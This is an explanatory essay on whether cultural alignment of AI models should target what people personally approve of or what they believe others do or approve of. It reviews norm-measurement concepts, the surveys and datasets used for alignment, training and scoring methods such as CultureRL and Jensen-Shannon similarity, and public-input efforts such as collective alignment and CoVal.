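# Should culturally aligned AI follow what people approve of or what they believe others do?

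## What a survey can measure about a social norm

Cultural alignment is the attempt to make an AI model's answers or conduct fit the values or norms of a particular population, such as the adults of one country. It requires an alignment target, a set of answers or judgments that developers train the model to match or use to score it. Opinion surveys are an obvious source because they can cover thousands of people and produce percentages that are easy to compare with a model's answers. But a social norm, one of the informal rules that govern behavior in a group, involves more than one quantity, and survey questions about the same norm can sound almost alike yet return very different numbers.

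Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of adults in a country approve of staff answering work messages at night. When pollsters ask adults to guess, the average guess is that 65% of others approve and that 80% of staff answer such messages. The share of staff who actually answer them is 45%. A user in that country asks an AI assistant whether to reply to a message the boss sent at 10 p.m. If the developer wants the assistant's advice to fit the local culture, it has to decide which of these four numbers to use.

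Personal approval is what a respondent thinks is right or acceptable (30% in the example). Perceived approval is what a respondent thinks other people approve of (65%). Perceived practice is what a respondent thinks other people do (80%). Actual practice is what people do, as observed or recorded (45%). Perceived approval and perceived practice together make up the perceived norm.

Asking whether the assistant should follow what people approve of or what they believe others do offers a choice between personal approval (the 30%) and perceived practice (the 80%), and leaves out perceived approval and actual practice. Personal approval and perceived practice differ in two ways, because the first concerns the respondent's own view of what ought to happen and the second concerns what other people do. If models built on these two targets give different advice, we can't tell from that comparison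 alone which difference is responsible. Perceived approval helps separate them because it differs from personal approval only in whose view it concerns, and from perceived practice only in being about approval rather than conduct.

*A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) sorts beliefs along the same two lines. A respondent's own belief about what should be done is a personal normative belief, and a belief about what others think should be done is a normative expectation. A belief about what others do is an empirical expectation. The remaining cell of the paper's table holds factual beliefs, such as the belief that a late reply pleases the boss. Actual practice has no cell because it is not a belief, but it determines whether an empirical expectation is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Norms* (2011) adds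 that a normative expectation is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about other people's beliefs, whereas an empirical expectation is a first-order belief about other people's behavior.

Bicchieri and colleagues wrote for organizations that run programs against child marriage and need to know whether anything has changed. The questionnaires these organizations commonly use cover knowledge, attitudes and practices, so they typically miss what people expect of one another. In the replacement items that Bicchieri and colleagues propose, a small change in wording can change what is measured. For personal approval, the interviewer remarks that some girls marry before they are 18 and asks whether this is good. For perceived approval, the interviewer asks how many out of 100 men aged 40 or older in the community think it is good. For perceived practice, the respondent estimates how many out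 of 100 married women aged 18 to 25 in the community married before 18. To measure practice itself, the interviewer also asks how old the respondent's own daughters were when they married.

One estimate concerns older men and the other young married women. *The G-NORM Scale*, a paper on measuring gender norms, points out that a question about a social norm has to specify whose conduct or approval it concerns, such as that of family, friends, or the community. "Most people" in the night-messages survey might mean the whole country, office workers, or the user's own department, and a respondent could reasonably give a different guess for each.

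A survey of personal approval needs to separate what people think they should do from what they think others should do. *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* used the example of playing the piano through headphones, with one item for the conviction that I should use headphones and another for the conviction that others should. The two convictions can differ. For example, a manager may think that she ought to reply to her own boss at night but that nobody on her staff should have to do the same.

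### Injunctive and descriptive norms

Psychologists mostly use a different pair of terms, which come from *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). Its abstract defines descriptive norms as what most others do and injunctive norms as what most others approve or disapprove of. Neither definition refers to what the respondent personally approves of, but readers often take "injunctive norm" to mean that. A developer who makes this mistake will think that a survey of personal approval has measured the injunctive norm.

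The mistake is understandable, because injunctive norms and personal convictions both concern what ought to be done. The body of the 1990 paper also defines injunctive norms more loosely than the abstract does, as "rules or beliefs as to what constitutes morally approved and disapproved conduct", without specifying whose beliefs. Some later classifications explicitly include both kinds of belief. *Norm-focused nudges influence pro-environmental choices and moderate post-choice emotional responses*, for example, divides injunctive norms into subjective social norms, which concern other people's opinions, and personal norms. Under that scheme, the 30% and the 65% both count as injunctive norms, so calling a survey result an injunctive norm no longer makes clear which of the two was measured.

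*Behavioral contagion on social media* defines injunctive norms as beliefs about what others approve of, then illustrates them with the fact that many people think organ donation is noble while far fewer register as donors. But this example describes what people themselves approve of. It would illustrate perceived approval only if it described their beliefs about whether others think donation is noble.

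The misreading is partly right, because what most others approve of, taken as a fact about the population, is personal approval added up. If everyone guessed correctly, the average guess would equal the true share and the confusion would do no harm. It does harm when the guesses are wrong, as in the invented country, where they are off by 35 percentage points. "Descriptive norm" has the same double meaning, since what most others do could be the 45% or the 80%. *Behavioral contagion on social media* avoids this ambiguity by calling the actual prevalence of a behavior a collective norm and using "descriptive norm" only for its perceived prevalence.

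Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, distinguish personal from injunctive norms with the example of a vegan choosing between a $5 steak and a $10 vegan meal. Knowing that most people eat meat, she may believe that others would see the steak as the more appropriate purchase, which is her injunctive norm. Her personal norm is that eating meat is wrong, and she buys the vegan meal. *Theory and practice of social norms interventions*, which lists confusing norms with attitudes first among eight pitfalls for health campaigns, gives an example of the opposite outcome, in which someone goes to church without wanting to, because others expect it.

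The vocabularies line up roughly as follows, with the invented figures in the last column.

| Quantity | How to find it out | Usual term in psychology | Bicchieri's term | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal approval | Ask: is it acceptable for staff to answer work messages at night? | Personal norm | Personal normative belief | 30% |
| Perceived approval | Ask: out of 100 adults here, how many find it acceptable? | Injunctive norm | Normative expectation | 65% |
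| Perceived practice | Ask: out of 100 staff here, how many do it? | Descriptive norm | Empirical expectation | 80% |
| Actual practice | Observe or record what staff do | Behavior, or collective norm | Behavior | 45% |

*Modelling social norms* likewise treats injunctive norms as the same thing as normative expectations, and descriptive norms as the same thing as empirical expectations. That is close enough for most purposes, but Bicchieri and colleagues use two of these terms differently. They count expected punishment as part of a normative expectation, so it covers what others might do to a person who ignores the boss as well as what they think of it. They use "descriptive norm" for a practice that people follow solely because they expect others to follow it, such as driving on the right.

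The 30% is a share of respondents, while the 65% is an average of their guesses. An average of 65% does not mean that 65% of respondents believe that others approve. Two countries could share that average even if nearly everyone in the first guesses about 65% and respondents in the second are split evenly between guesses of 30% and 100%.

### Pluralistic ignorance and its neighbors

In the invented country, most people do not approve of night-time replies, but most seem to think that most others approve. About a century ago, the social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the idea of pluralistic ignorance for situations like this, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, includes mistakes about peers' feelings and private behavior as well as their attitudes, which would cover the gap between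 80% and 45%. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* gives a stricter definition, in which people who hold the majority opinion wrongly believe they are in the minority. It is better to keep the mistake about practice separate from the mistake about approval, because correcting one need not correct the other. A worker who learns that only 45% of staff reply at night may still think that most people approve of those who do.

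Pluralistic ignorance and the false consensus effect are compatible, although they sound like opposites. In the false consensus effect, people think their own choices are more common than people who choose otherwise think they are. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *False consensus effect*, stress that the effect is relative. A man who would walk a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few would join him, but he finds his choice less odd than other people do. Ross and his colleagues add that both the minority and the majority might still guess wrongly because of pluralistic ignorance.

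The example can show false consensus and pluralistic ignorance at once. Suppose the 30% who approve of night-time replies guess, on average, that 79% of people approve, and the other 70% guess 59%. The overall average is still 0.3 × 79 + 0.7 × 59 = 65. Those who approve guess higher than those who don't, and this variation with the guesser's own view is false consensus. Both groups also guess far above the true 30%, and this error is pluralistic ignorance. The stricter definition fits too, because the 70% typically believe that they are in the minority.

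The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that one does not privately hold, out of concern for one's reputation. An employee who tells colleagues that late replies show commitment, but resents them, is falsifying a preference. Pluralistic ignorance is a mistaken belief about what others think or do. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that the literature blurs the two, and they cite a widely used review that defines pluralistic ignorance as complying with a norm while privately rejecting it. They are right to separate them, since either can occur alone. Office workers who all praise late replies, and all know that the others are pretending, falsify their preferences without misjudging one another. If students overestimate how much their peers drink, but nobody ever asks them to take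 a stand on drinking, there is only pluralistic ignorance. The two often reinforce each other. In the extreme case that Bicchieri and colleagues describe, people endorse a practice in public for fear of what others would think, and each endorsement gives everyone else further evidence that the practice has support.

People can conform without being mistaken or pretending. A worker who knows exactly how many colleagues reply at night, and replies because they do, is conforming. Conformity can sustain pluralistic ignorance, because colleagues see the reply and not the reluctance behind it, but it also occurs when everyone is well informed.

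Ross and Wang go further and suggest that a typical student who drinks with the crowd may have no settled view about whether people should drink like that, in which case a questionnaire has no existing attitude to measure. If they are right, asking the question creates part of any figure like the 30%. That seems plausible for habits nobody discusses, but much less so for matters people argue about, which presumably include night-time messages from the boss.

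### Honest answers and careful guesses

A person who hides an opinion from colleagues may well hide it from an interviewer too. Ross and Wang expect people who falsify their preferences to report the false one unless they believe the interviewer shares their minority view. This is one source of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Bicchieri and colleagues note that the pressure can distort answers in either direction. Parents who talk to a children's charity may understate their support for early marriage to please the charity, or overstate it to please the neighbors.

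The second distortion is a bigger problem for anyone trying to detect pluralistic ignorance. If respondents report what they think others approve of as their own view, measured personal approval moves toward perceived approval and the gap between them disappears from the data. In the invented country, a poll that returned 60% approval when the true figure was 30% would leave a gap of only five points, and an analyst would conclude that people there understand one another quite well. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises the same worry about machines. If designers choose a robot's norms by asking people which ones they prefer, the robot may end up following rules that many members of the community would like to drop. So a developer who wants an AI to follow personal approval can't avoid the problem of pluralistic ignorance just by asking people what they personally approve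 of.

Bicchieri and colleagues favor the randomized response technique as one remedy. Each respondent tosses a coin in secret, says "yes" if it lands tails, and answers truthfully if it lands heads. Suppose that 1,000 people in the invented country do this when asked whether they approve. About 500 get tails and say "yes". Of the 500 who get heads, 150 approve and say "yes", and 350 say "no". Only people who got heads can say "no", and they are about half the sample, so the researcher doubles the 35% who said "no" and estimates that 70% do not approve. A "yes" does not show whether the person who gave it approves. The method works only if respondents trust that the coin hides their answers, and it cannot correct for people who deceive themselves.

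People may be more willing to admit that others approve of something awkward than that they approve of it themselves, although in a small village they may still protect the village's good name. But when a survey asks what others approve of or do, respondents have little reason to think hard about their guess, and may just project their own opinion onto everyone else. Experimenters therefore sometimes pay for accuracy. Bicchieri and Chavez did so in a bargaining game in which a proposer suggested how to split $10 and a responder could accept or reject it. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. Proposers earned $1 for each correct guess about how many responders thought a given option fair, but they still overestimated how many would call the coin toss fair. Bicchieri and colleagues expect payment to improve guesses, though they acknowledge that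 some researchers have found little difference.

A questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people actually do. In the bargaining game, which had real money at stake, 12% of proposers chose to keep the $8. Bicchieri and colleagues suspect that fewer would have admitted to that choice in a hypothetical question. Staff who say that they answer the boss at night, or that they never do, may also be tempted to misreport their behavior. The 45% would have to come from something like message logs, which cover only the firms that keep them and are willing to share them.

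## What the surveys used to align AI actually ask

The vast majority of studies on cultural alignment reuse existing surveys, such as the World Values Survey, Geert Hofstede's questionnaire on national cultures and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, according to Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) attributes the popularity of the World Values Survey partly to its multiple-choice format, which makes answers easy to compare numerically. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, add that these surveys already cover people across the world. Neither reason concerns whether the questions measure approval, perception or practice, which we have to determine from their wording.

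### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey, an academic project, asks largely the same questions of population samples in dozens of countries, with a new wave every five to ten years. Much of the alignment work uses the seventh wave (2017 to 2022). According to that wave's master questionnaire, interviewers introduce the survey as a study of "what people value in life" and explain that there are no right or wrong answers. But the questions record several different things.

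| What the answer records | Wording in the seventh wave |
|---|---|
| Personal approval | Whether avoiding a fare "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between" |
| Personal priority | "How important is God in your life?" |
| General belief about others | Whether "most people can be trusted" |
| Perceived practice | Of officials and other groups: "how many do you believe are involved in corruption?" |
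| Self-reported conduct | "how often do you attend religious services these days?" |

In the "justifiable" items, respondents rate 19 actions, including cheating on taxes, divorce and a man beating his wife, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The items appear under the heading "Ethical values and norms", but respondents give their own judgment on every one. The Greek version of the eighth-wave questionnaire, the World Values Survey's *WVS 2025 Questionnaire* (2025), has 16 items under the same heading.

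The trust question is about other people, but not about any specific action. Someone who thinks one should be "very careful" may expect strangers to steal, lie or merely be unreliable, so the answer is weak evidence about any particular norm.

Interviewers ask about corruption in much more detail. They ask whether accepting a bribe is justifiable, how many civil servants are involved in corruption, how often ordinary people have to pay bribes, and how great the risk is of being held accountable. Nearly everyone in a country may well condemn bribery and also believe that officials take bribes. A developer who treats all these answers as the country's "values" would train a model to match a moral judgment on one question and a pessimistic belief about officials on another.

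None of the first 234 questions is about what other people approve of. Questions like these could therefore produce the 30% in the night-messages example, and perhaps something like the 80%, but not the 65%.

They couldn't yield the 45% either, because the conduct items record only what respondents say about themselves. For signing a petition, the options are "have done", "might do" and "would never do", and "might do" isn't conduct. The World Values Survey data description lists face-to-face interviews as the main method, whereas Americans answered online or by telephone. If people are franker in a web form than with an interviewer, some of the difference between countries comes from the method.

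*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) nevertheless argues that more than 1,000 questionnaires per country ensure that the data "reflects real human behavior to some extent". A large sample reduces the random error in an estimate of what people say, but their opinions about fare-dodging still don't measure how many people do it.

### Other questionnaires and the etiquette guides

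Hofstede's questionnaire is even further from asking about norms. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 questions besides those on the respondent's background. Fourteen ask how important something is to the respondent, such as having a boss they can respect or keeping time free for fun. Five are about the respondent's condition, including health, happiness and national pride. Four ask how far the respondent agrees with a general statement, and one of these, that an organization's rules "should not be broken", comes close to asking about personal approval. Only one question asks the respondent to report on other people, by saying how often, in their experience, subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss.

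Researchers then convert the answers into six national dimensions. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, give the formula, which for each dimension takes four questions:

dimension = λ₀(Q₀ − Q₁) + λ₁(Q₂ − Q₃) + C

The Qs are answers, the λs are weights, and C is a constant. According to UBC Sauder's *Values Survey Module (VSM)*, one of the questions used to calculate the uncertainty avoidance dimension is "How often do you feel nervous or tense?" The answers may well differ between countries, but feeling tense is not a rule that people follow.

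The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Human Values Scale takes an indirect route. As the German social science institute GESIS describes it, respondents hear 21 short portraits of people to whom different things matter and indicate how similar each person is to themselves. Researchers infer personal values from the resemblances. The method may get around some reluctance to state one's values outright, but it doesn't touch on what the neighbors think. (The GLOBE questionnaire, which asks about a society both as it is and as it should be, is an exception among the well-known instruments.)

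GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset that Durmus and colleagues built, combines 2,203 Pew questions with 353 from the World Values Survey. One of the Pew-style items asks about personal approval. It begins "Do you personally believe" and asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. In one experiment, however, Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would answer, which is a question about other people's views. The model put 73.9% on "morally unacceptable", while only about 31% of Russians had chosen that option. The researchers compared the model's guess with Russians' own answers but had no data on what Russians guess about one another, so the result doesn't show whether the model reproduced a misconception common in Russia or made an error of its own.

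Etiquette datasets start from sources other than polls. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) took rules for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website whose compilers interview community members and have experts, religious leaders and academics check the results. A GPT-4 model turned the rules into 2,633 short stories, each ending with a question about whether someone's action was socially acceptable. One rule for Egypt is that a guest should leave a little food on the plate. In the matching story, Michael finishes everything, so the correct answer is "no". A story that neither follows nor breaks a rule of the country gets the label "neutral".

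A label of this kind is probably closest to perceived approval, since informants describe what people in their community accept. But it comes from selected informants and carries no percentage, so a rule that 95% of Egyptians endorse looks the same as one that 55% endorse. Rao and colleagues had workers in the United States, Mexico and India check, among other things, whether the rule followed from the website's text and whether the label followed from the rule, and the workers agreed 84.2% of the time on average. These checks didn't require any Egyptian to say whether the rule about the plate still holds. CultureAtlas, a separate dataset despite its similar name, takes its material from encyclopedia articles, which raises the same difficulty.

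Some projects train models on one kind of source and test them on another. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) trained models on conversations generated partly from Cultural Atlas norms, then tested the models on 44 World Values Survey questions. They call that part of the survey "Social Values, Norms, Stereotypes", but the heading in the master questionnaire has "attitudes" instead of "norms", and its items are mostly about what matters to the respondent or what the respondent agrees with.

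### From answers to a target

Whatever the source, a developer has to choose questions, reduce the answers to a summary that represents a country, and apply that summary to a model. Three common ways to apply it are to include it in the prompt, fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples, and reward the model during training for answers that match the summary.

Most researchers acknowledge that treating each country as a single unit is a simplification. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which tested ten models on 63 Hofstede and World Values Survey items, calls it "a gross simplification" but defends it as a bird's-eye view. Reducing each country to its most common answer loses more detail. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States, 52.6% of respondents said violence against other people is never justifiable, compared with 39.6% in the file for Malaysia. "Never"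 is the most common answer in both, so the two countries would get the same target, even though about 60% of Malaysian respondents chose something else (many only a point or two up the scale).

*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward route. It keeps a survey question only if the prevailing answers differ significantly across countries, then uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to select those tied to cultural themes such as gender roles or family obligations, which leaves 62 questions. This filter excludes convictions that every country shares from the target, however firmly people hold them.

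Next, Zhao and colleagues shorten each question to a concept. For example, the question of whether work should come first "even if it means less spare time" becomes "Work prioritization over leisure". An algorithm groups the concepts by meaning into eight clusters. The researchers then combine each concept with a country's dominant answer to make statements, such as that Turks agree that work should always come first. They call these statements the norm pool.

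They trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, using 500 questions for each of nine countries. For each question, the system finds the nearest cluster and retrieves the target country's statements, or discards the question if no cluster is close. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, scores the trained model's answer +1 if it supports at least one statement, −1 if it contradicts any of them, and 0 if it is evasive or off topic.

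The model produces several answers to each question. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.83, so the adjusted values are roughly 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the others less likely. An evasive answer earns 0, but training discourages it here because most of the other answers matched the majority view.

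The method moves models closer to the survey answers. On a 100-point measure of similarity to the actual spread of answers, the model for Iraq rose from 70.80 to 86.35, and the one for the United States from 74.37 to 76.72. A single model that Zhao and colleagues trained on all nine countries scored 83.80 for Iraq and 84.72 for the United States. However, the reward depends only on the most common answer, while the measure also gives credit for matching minority answers, so a model that always gave the most common answer could earn every reward and still not match the spread.

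Wang, Zhu and Sang, in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, use reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They take five survey questions on each of 13 topics and have the model itself write the norms. In the version that worked best, the model is given each question with the country's top answer, writes a "low-level" norm for it, and then condenses these norms into a "high-level" one. Wang and colleagues then either add the norms to the prompt for test questions on the same topic, or fine-tune the model on reasoning it wrote when given the norms, so that the prompt no longer needs to include them.

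Adding norms to the prompt raised the score of their largest model from 65.55 to 68.24. The score reached 66.40 when the model wrote the norms from the topic alone, without survey data, but only 65.94 when the norms were based on the full ranking of answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra answers add noise. This result is to be expected, because their scoring counts the majority answer as the truth and gives no credit for knowing what the minority thinks.

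### Whether approval data are norms

Zhao and colleagues say that each statement in the pool represents "a culturally grounded normative expectation". In Bicchieri's terms, that would be perceived approval, but on these subjects the survey asked respondents only for their own opinions. The statements are the most common of those opinions, reworded as expectations.

The rewording can affect what users read. When asked whether work is the main part of life, the model trained for Turkey replied that there is often "a strong emphasis on hard work" in the Turkish cultural context. Survey interviewers had asked Turks whether they themselves agreed with statements about work, but a user could reasonably take the reply as a report of what employers and relatives in Turkey expect.

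Wang and colleagues define cultural norms more broadly, as shared beliefs or values and the behaviors that support them, such as "standards of conduct that are met with social approval or disapproval". In their example for the United States, interviewers asked Americans whether they believe in God, life after death, hell and heaven, and how important God is in their lives. The resulting high-level norm is that Americans "hold and express core religious beliefs", which significantly influence how they understand the world. None of the questions was about expressing beliefs, and the example fits at most the broad part of the definition, because a belief in heaven is not a standard of conduct.

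The label "norm" is reasonable where people judge one another's views correctly, as they may do about theft and many of the other "justifiable" items, because personal approval then identifies the norm well enough. A developer might also want a model to reflect people's values whether or not they amount to norms, but those should be called values or majority opinions. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, state the usual requirement that a valid measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. An approval question used to measure norms fails that test in the night-messages country. A norm pool there would contain the statement that staff should not answer at night, and an employee who relied on it would be surprised by the reaction at work. The World Values Survey's own documentation describes its subject as "cultural values, attitudes and beliefs",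 which is more careful than the wording many of its users choose.

### How the scoring works

For a yes/no question, the simplest score compares the share of the time that the model says yes, p, with the share in the target, q:

similarity = 1 − |p − q|

A model that says yes half the time when asked whether to answer the boss at night scores 1 − |0.50 − 0.30| = 0.80 against personal approval. The other entries in this table use the same formula.

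| Model says yes | Personal approval (30%) | Perceived approval (65%) | Perceived practice (80%) | Actual practice (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 50% of the time | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The model in the middle row could be answering by coin toss and still score 0.95 against actual practice, so a high score may only mean that the target is near 50%. Against perceived approval, it scores the same as the model that says yes 80% of the time, because the 65% target is halfway between 50% and 80%. The perceived approval column also treats an average guess as a share of yes answers, which is convenient but not quite right.

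Survey questions usually have more than two options, so researchers use measures that compare whole distributions. This is distribution matching. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the model's distribution over the options k and Q is the population's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and it changes if P and Q trade places. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes that asymmetry by comparing both with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

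JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Zhao and colleagues report one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Durmus and colleagues use one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, and average it over questions. The two measures are easy to confuse but produce quite different scores. With base-2 logarithms, the coin-tossing model scores 0.97 against personal approval by the divergence and 0.83 by the distance. Against perceived practice, it scores 0.93 and 0.73. Changing the target from approval to perceived practice therefore lowers the score by 0.04 using the divergence and by 0.10 using the distance.

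Wang and colleagues score single answers instead. They write the majority answers to N questions as numbers a₁ to a_N, write the model's answers as r₁ to r_N, and compute

score = 100 × (1 − √[Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²] / maximum distance)

On the night-messages question alone, this measure scores an answer as either right or wrong. A model that says "no" would get 100 if the developer's survey measured personal approval or actual practice, and 0 if it measured perceived approval or perceived practice, for which the right answer is "yes".

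### Closed questions and open answers

These scores are all based on the assumption that a model's choice among fixed options is a good guide to what it will tell users. Kabir and colleagues tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with ten questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's survey. They told each model to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They asked each question in four forms: with the original options, with the options or scale reversed, as a proposition that required a clear stance, and as a proposition the model could respond to freely. GPT-4o converted the free answers back into survey options. The first two authors checked a sample of 200 conversions and found about 96% of them accurate.

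Reversing the scale should change nothing. But when GPT-4o rated the importance of God as a German, it gave 6 out of 10 on the original scale and 8 on the reversed one, which corresponds to 3 on the original. Kabir and colleagues also computed a score that gives partial credit for near misses:

credit = 1 − |model's answer − survey answer| / (number of options − 1)

GPT-4's average score on the World Values Survey questions for the United States fell from 73.89% to 49.44% when the scale was reversed. For Germany, with questions in German, Llama 3.3 scored 51.11% on the closed questions and 86.67% when it could answer freely.

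The results from Kabir and colleagues support the claim that question format matters a great deal, which is weaker than their conclusion that models align better with cultures when the format is less constrained. DeepSeek-R1's score for Germany, with questions in English, fell from 89.44% on closed questions to 75.00% on free ones, and with only ten questions, a couple of changed answers can shift a score considerably. The content of the Hofstede items also changed between formats. The closed version asks how important pleasant colleagues are, from the man's perspective, while the open version asks for an opinion on the claim that "for the Germans" they are of utmost importance. That replaces a personal priority with a belief about a nation, so a difference in the answers may not be due to format.

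The models in that study are also old. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites earlier work that found larger models fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, but less so on controversial topics, which matter most for cultural alignment.

In case studies by Zhao and colleagues, a model given ordinary fine-tuning and one trained with the norm pool both picked the dominant cultural answer on the relevant survey questions. A closed test would have rated them as equally aligned on those questions. In open conversation, however, the fine-tuned model made general remarks about how much people vary, while the other kept to the majority view. GPT-4o also preferred the second model's open answers for most countries, but it was shown the survey-derived statements when judging, so its preference shows that the answers agreed with those statements, not that Iraqis or Turks would like them better.

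Instead of using a survey, Liu, Samir and colleagues gave GPT-4o and human annotators the plots of films from China, India, Iran and the United States and had them write down the social rules at work in each story. Other people from those countries rated the model's rules about as accurate as the human ones but less specific to the culture, and the model largely avoided stereotypes. The stereotypes came back when the researchers had the model rate how far people from a given country would agree with a rule. The researchers had told the human annotators to write rules that they thought others in their culture would accept. This makes the study one of the few in the field to collect something like perceived approval, although the data came from 88 people and the researchers didn't set out to measure it.

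## The case for following what people approve of

Developers often use personal approval as the alignment target because the available surveys recorded it, but they can also choose it on principle. A target built from approval resembles a vote, since each respondent's own judgment counts once. Asking people how their neighbors will vote may forecast an election well, but a country would still count the votes to decide who won.

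*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who describes the goal as "fair principles for alignment that receive reflective endorsement" despite widespread moral disagreement. People can endorse something only for themselves. In the night-messages country, the average guess is that 65% of adults approve, but a guess about others is not an endorsement, and many of the people who guessed high disapprove. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of collective consent, similarly assumes that the legitimacy of what a society accepts depends on how well it represents and respects the input of the people it affects.

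People also know their own views better than anyone else's. An assistant that matched the 65% would tell the user that most adults think it is fine for staff to answer the boss at 10 p.m. The user might then reply, which would make night-time replies look even more widely supported. Matching the 30% would avoid passing on a norm that most people privately reject. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) add in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that reports of what a community expects may favor its most visible norms, repeat stereotypes, and lag behind changes in its members' own views.

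One weakness of the comparison with voting is that voters know what they are voting on. Someone who told a World Values Survey interviewer that divorce is never justifiable did not agree that a machine should advise other people accordingly. A worker may disapprove of replying to work messages at night but still want an assistant to mention that the boss expects a reply. Approval alone does not establish a norm or consent to a model's conduct. Surveying people directly about model behavior comes closer to getting their consent.

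### Asking the public how models should behave

The projects that match models to attitude surveys follow what people approve of in practice, mostly without arguing for it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people more directly what they approve of. About 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed model replies on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four replies by their own preference and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, a document OpenAI publishes that sets out how its models should behave.

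Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The ranking model had already trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company is still investing in collective alignment, but staff from across the company approve the final text, so the public's role is closer to advising than to voting.

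A developer can also write the principles itself. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes how this works in constitutional AI, an approach Anthropic introduced. Developers prompt a model to respond in line with objectives they set in advance, then train it further on those responses. This method follows public approval only to the extent that the public influences the objectives.

Rankings show which reply people liked but not why. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released criteria that the same participants rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), along with criteria the participants wrote themselves. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One of its criteria is to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant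 Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For this prompt, they are a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their participant pool. Participants also didn't have to know anything about Senegal to rate the criteria.

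In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, while the crowd's combined ranking favored it about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore match the combined ranking better than they match a typical person's choices, and a developer who looks only at that ranking will overestimate how much people agree.

### Social pressure, harmful majorities and private exceptions

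Because of social desirability bias, a survey of approval may not measure approval at all. Defenders can reply that the fault is in the questionnaire and that a better one can reduce it. Besides using the secret coin toss, researchers can add a separate question where people can report the respectable view. Yao and colleagues had participants answer once for their community and once for themselves, and told them not to substitute the mainstream position for their own. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same, so participants could evidently tell the two perspectives apart, though that doesn't prove that the personal answers were frank.

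Another method is the factorial survey, in which respondents judge short scenarios that vary in several details at once, so they can't easily tell which detail interests the researcher. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) uses this method to compare people with eleven language models. In each task, about 500 members of an online panel rated eight scenarios each. No method removes the bias completely. The remaining bias probably matters most where public and private views diverge, which is where following approval was supposed to help.

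A vote can also go against a minority. If 70% of a country approves of landlords turning away members of a religious minority, a model that matches approval will endorse this too. Following perceived norms wouldn't obviously protect the minority either, because people who live among a prejudiced majority will often report its prejudice accurately. The usual reply is to set limits that approval can't change. The Model Spec contains hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and OpenAI says that public input is less likely to alter rules higher in the document's hierarchy. But the company sets those limits, so a defender who relies on them no longer holds that approval settles everything.

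Dong and colleagues instead build the protection into the way approval is counted. In one of their rules, a group S out of n voters can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and

share of options that everyone in S prefers to it > 1 − |S|/n

Each CoVal prompt has four replies. If everyone in a group ranks a reply last, they all prefer the other three, so the group can block that reply if it makes up more than a quarter of the voters. For example, 26 people out of 100 could block a reply that the other 74 accept. Dong and colleagues applied a simple majority rule to 319 CoVal prompts. In 50 of them, the rule let through at least one reply that a minority could have blocked.

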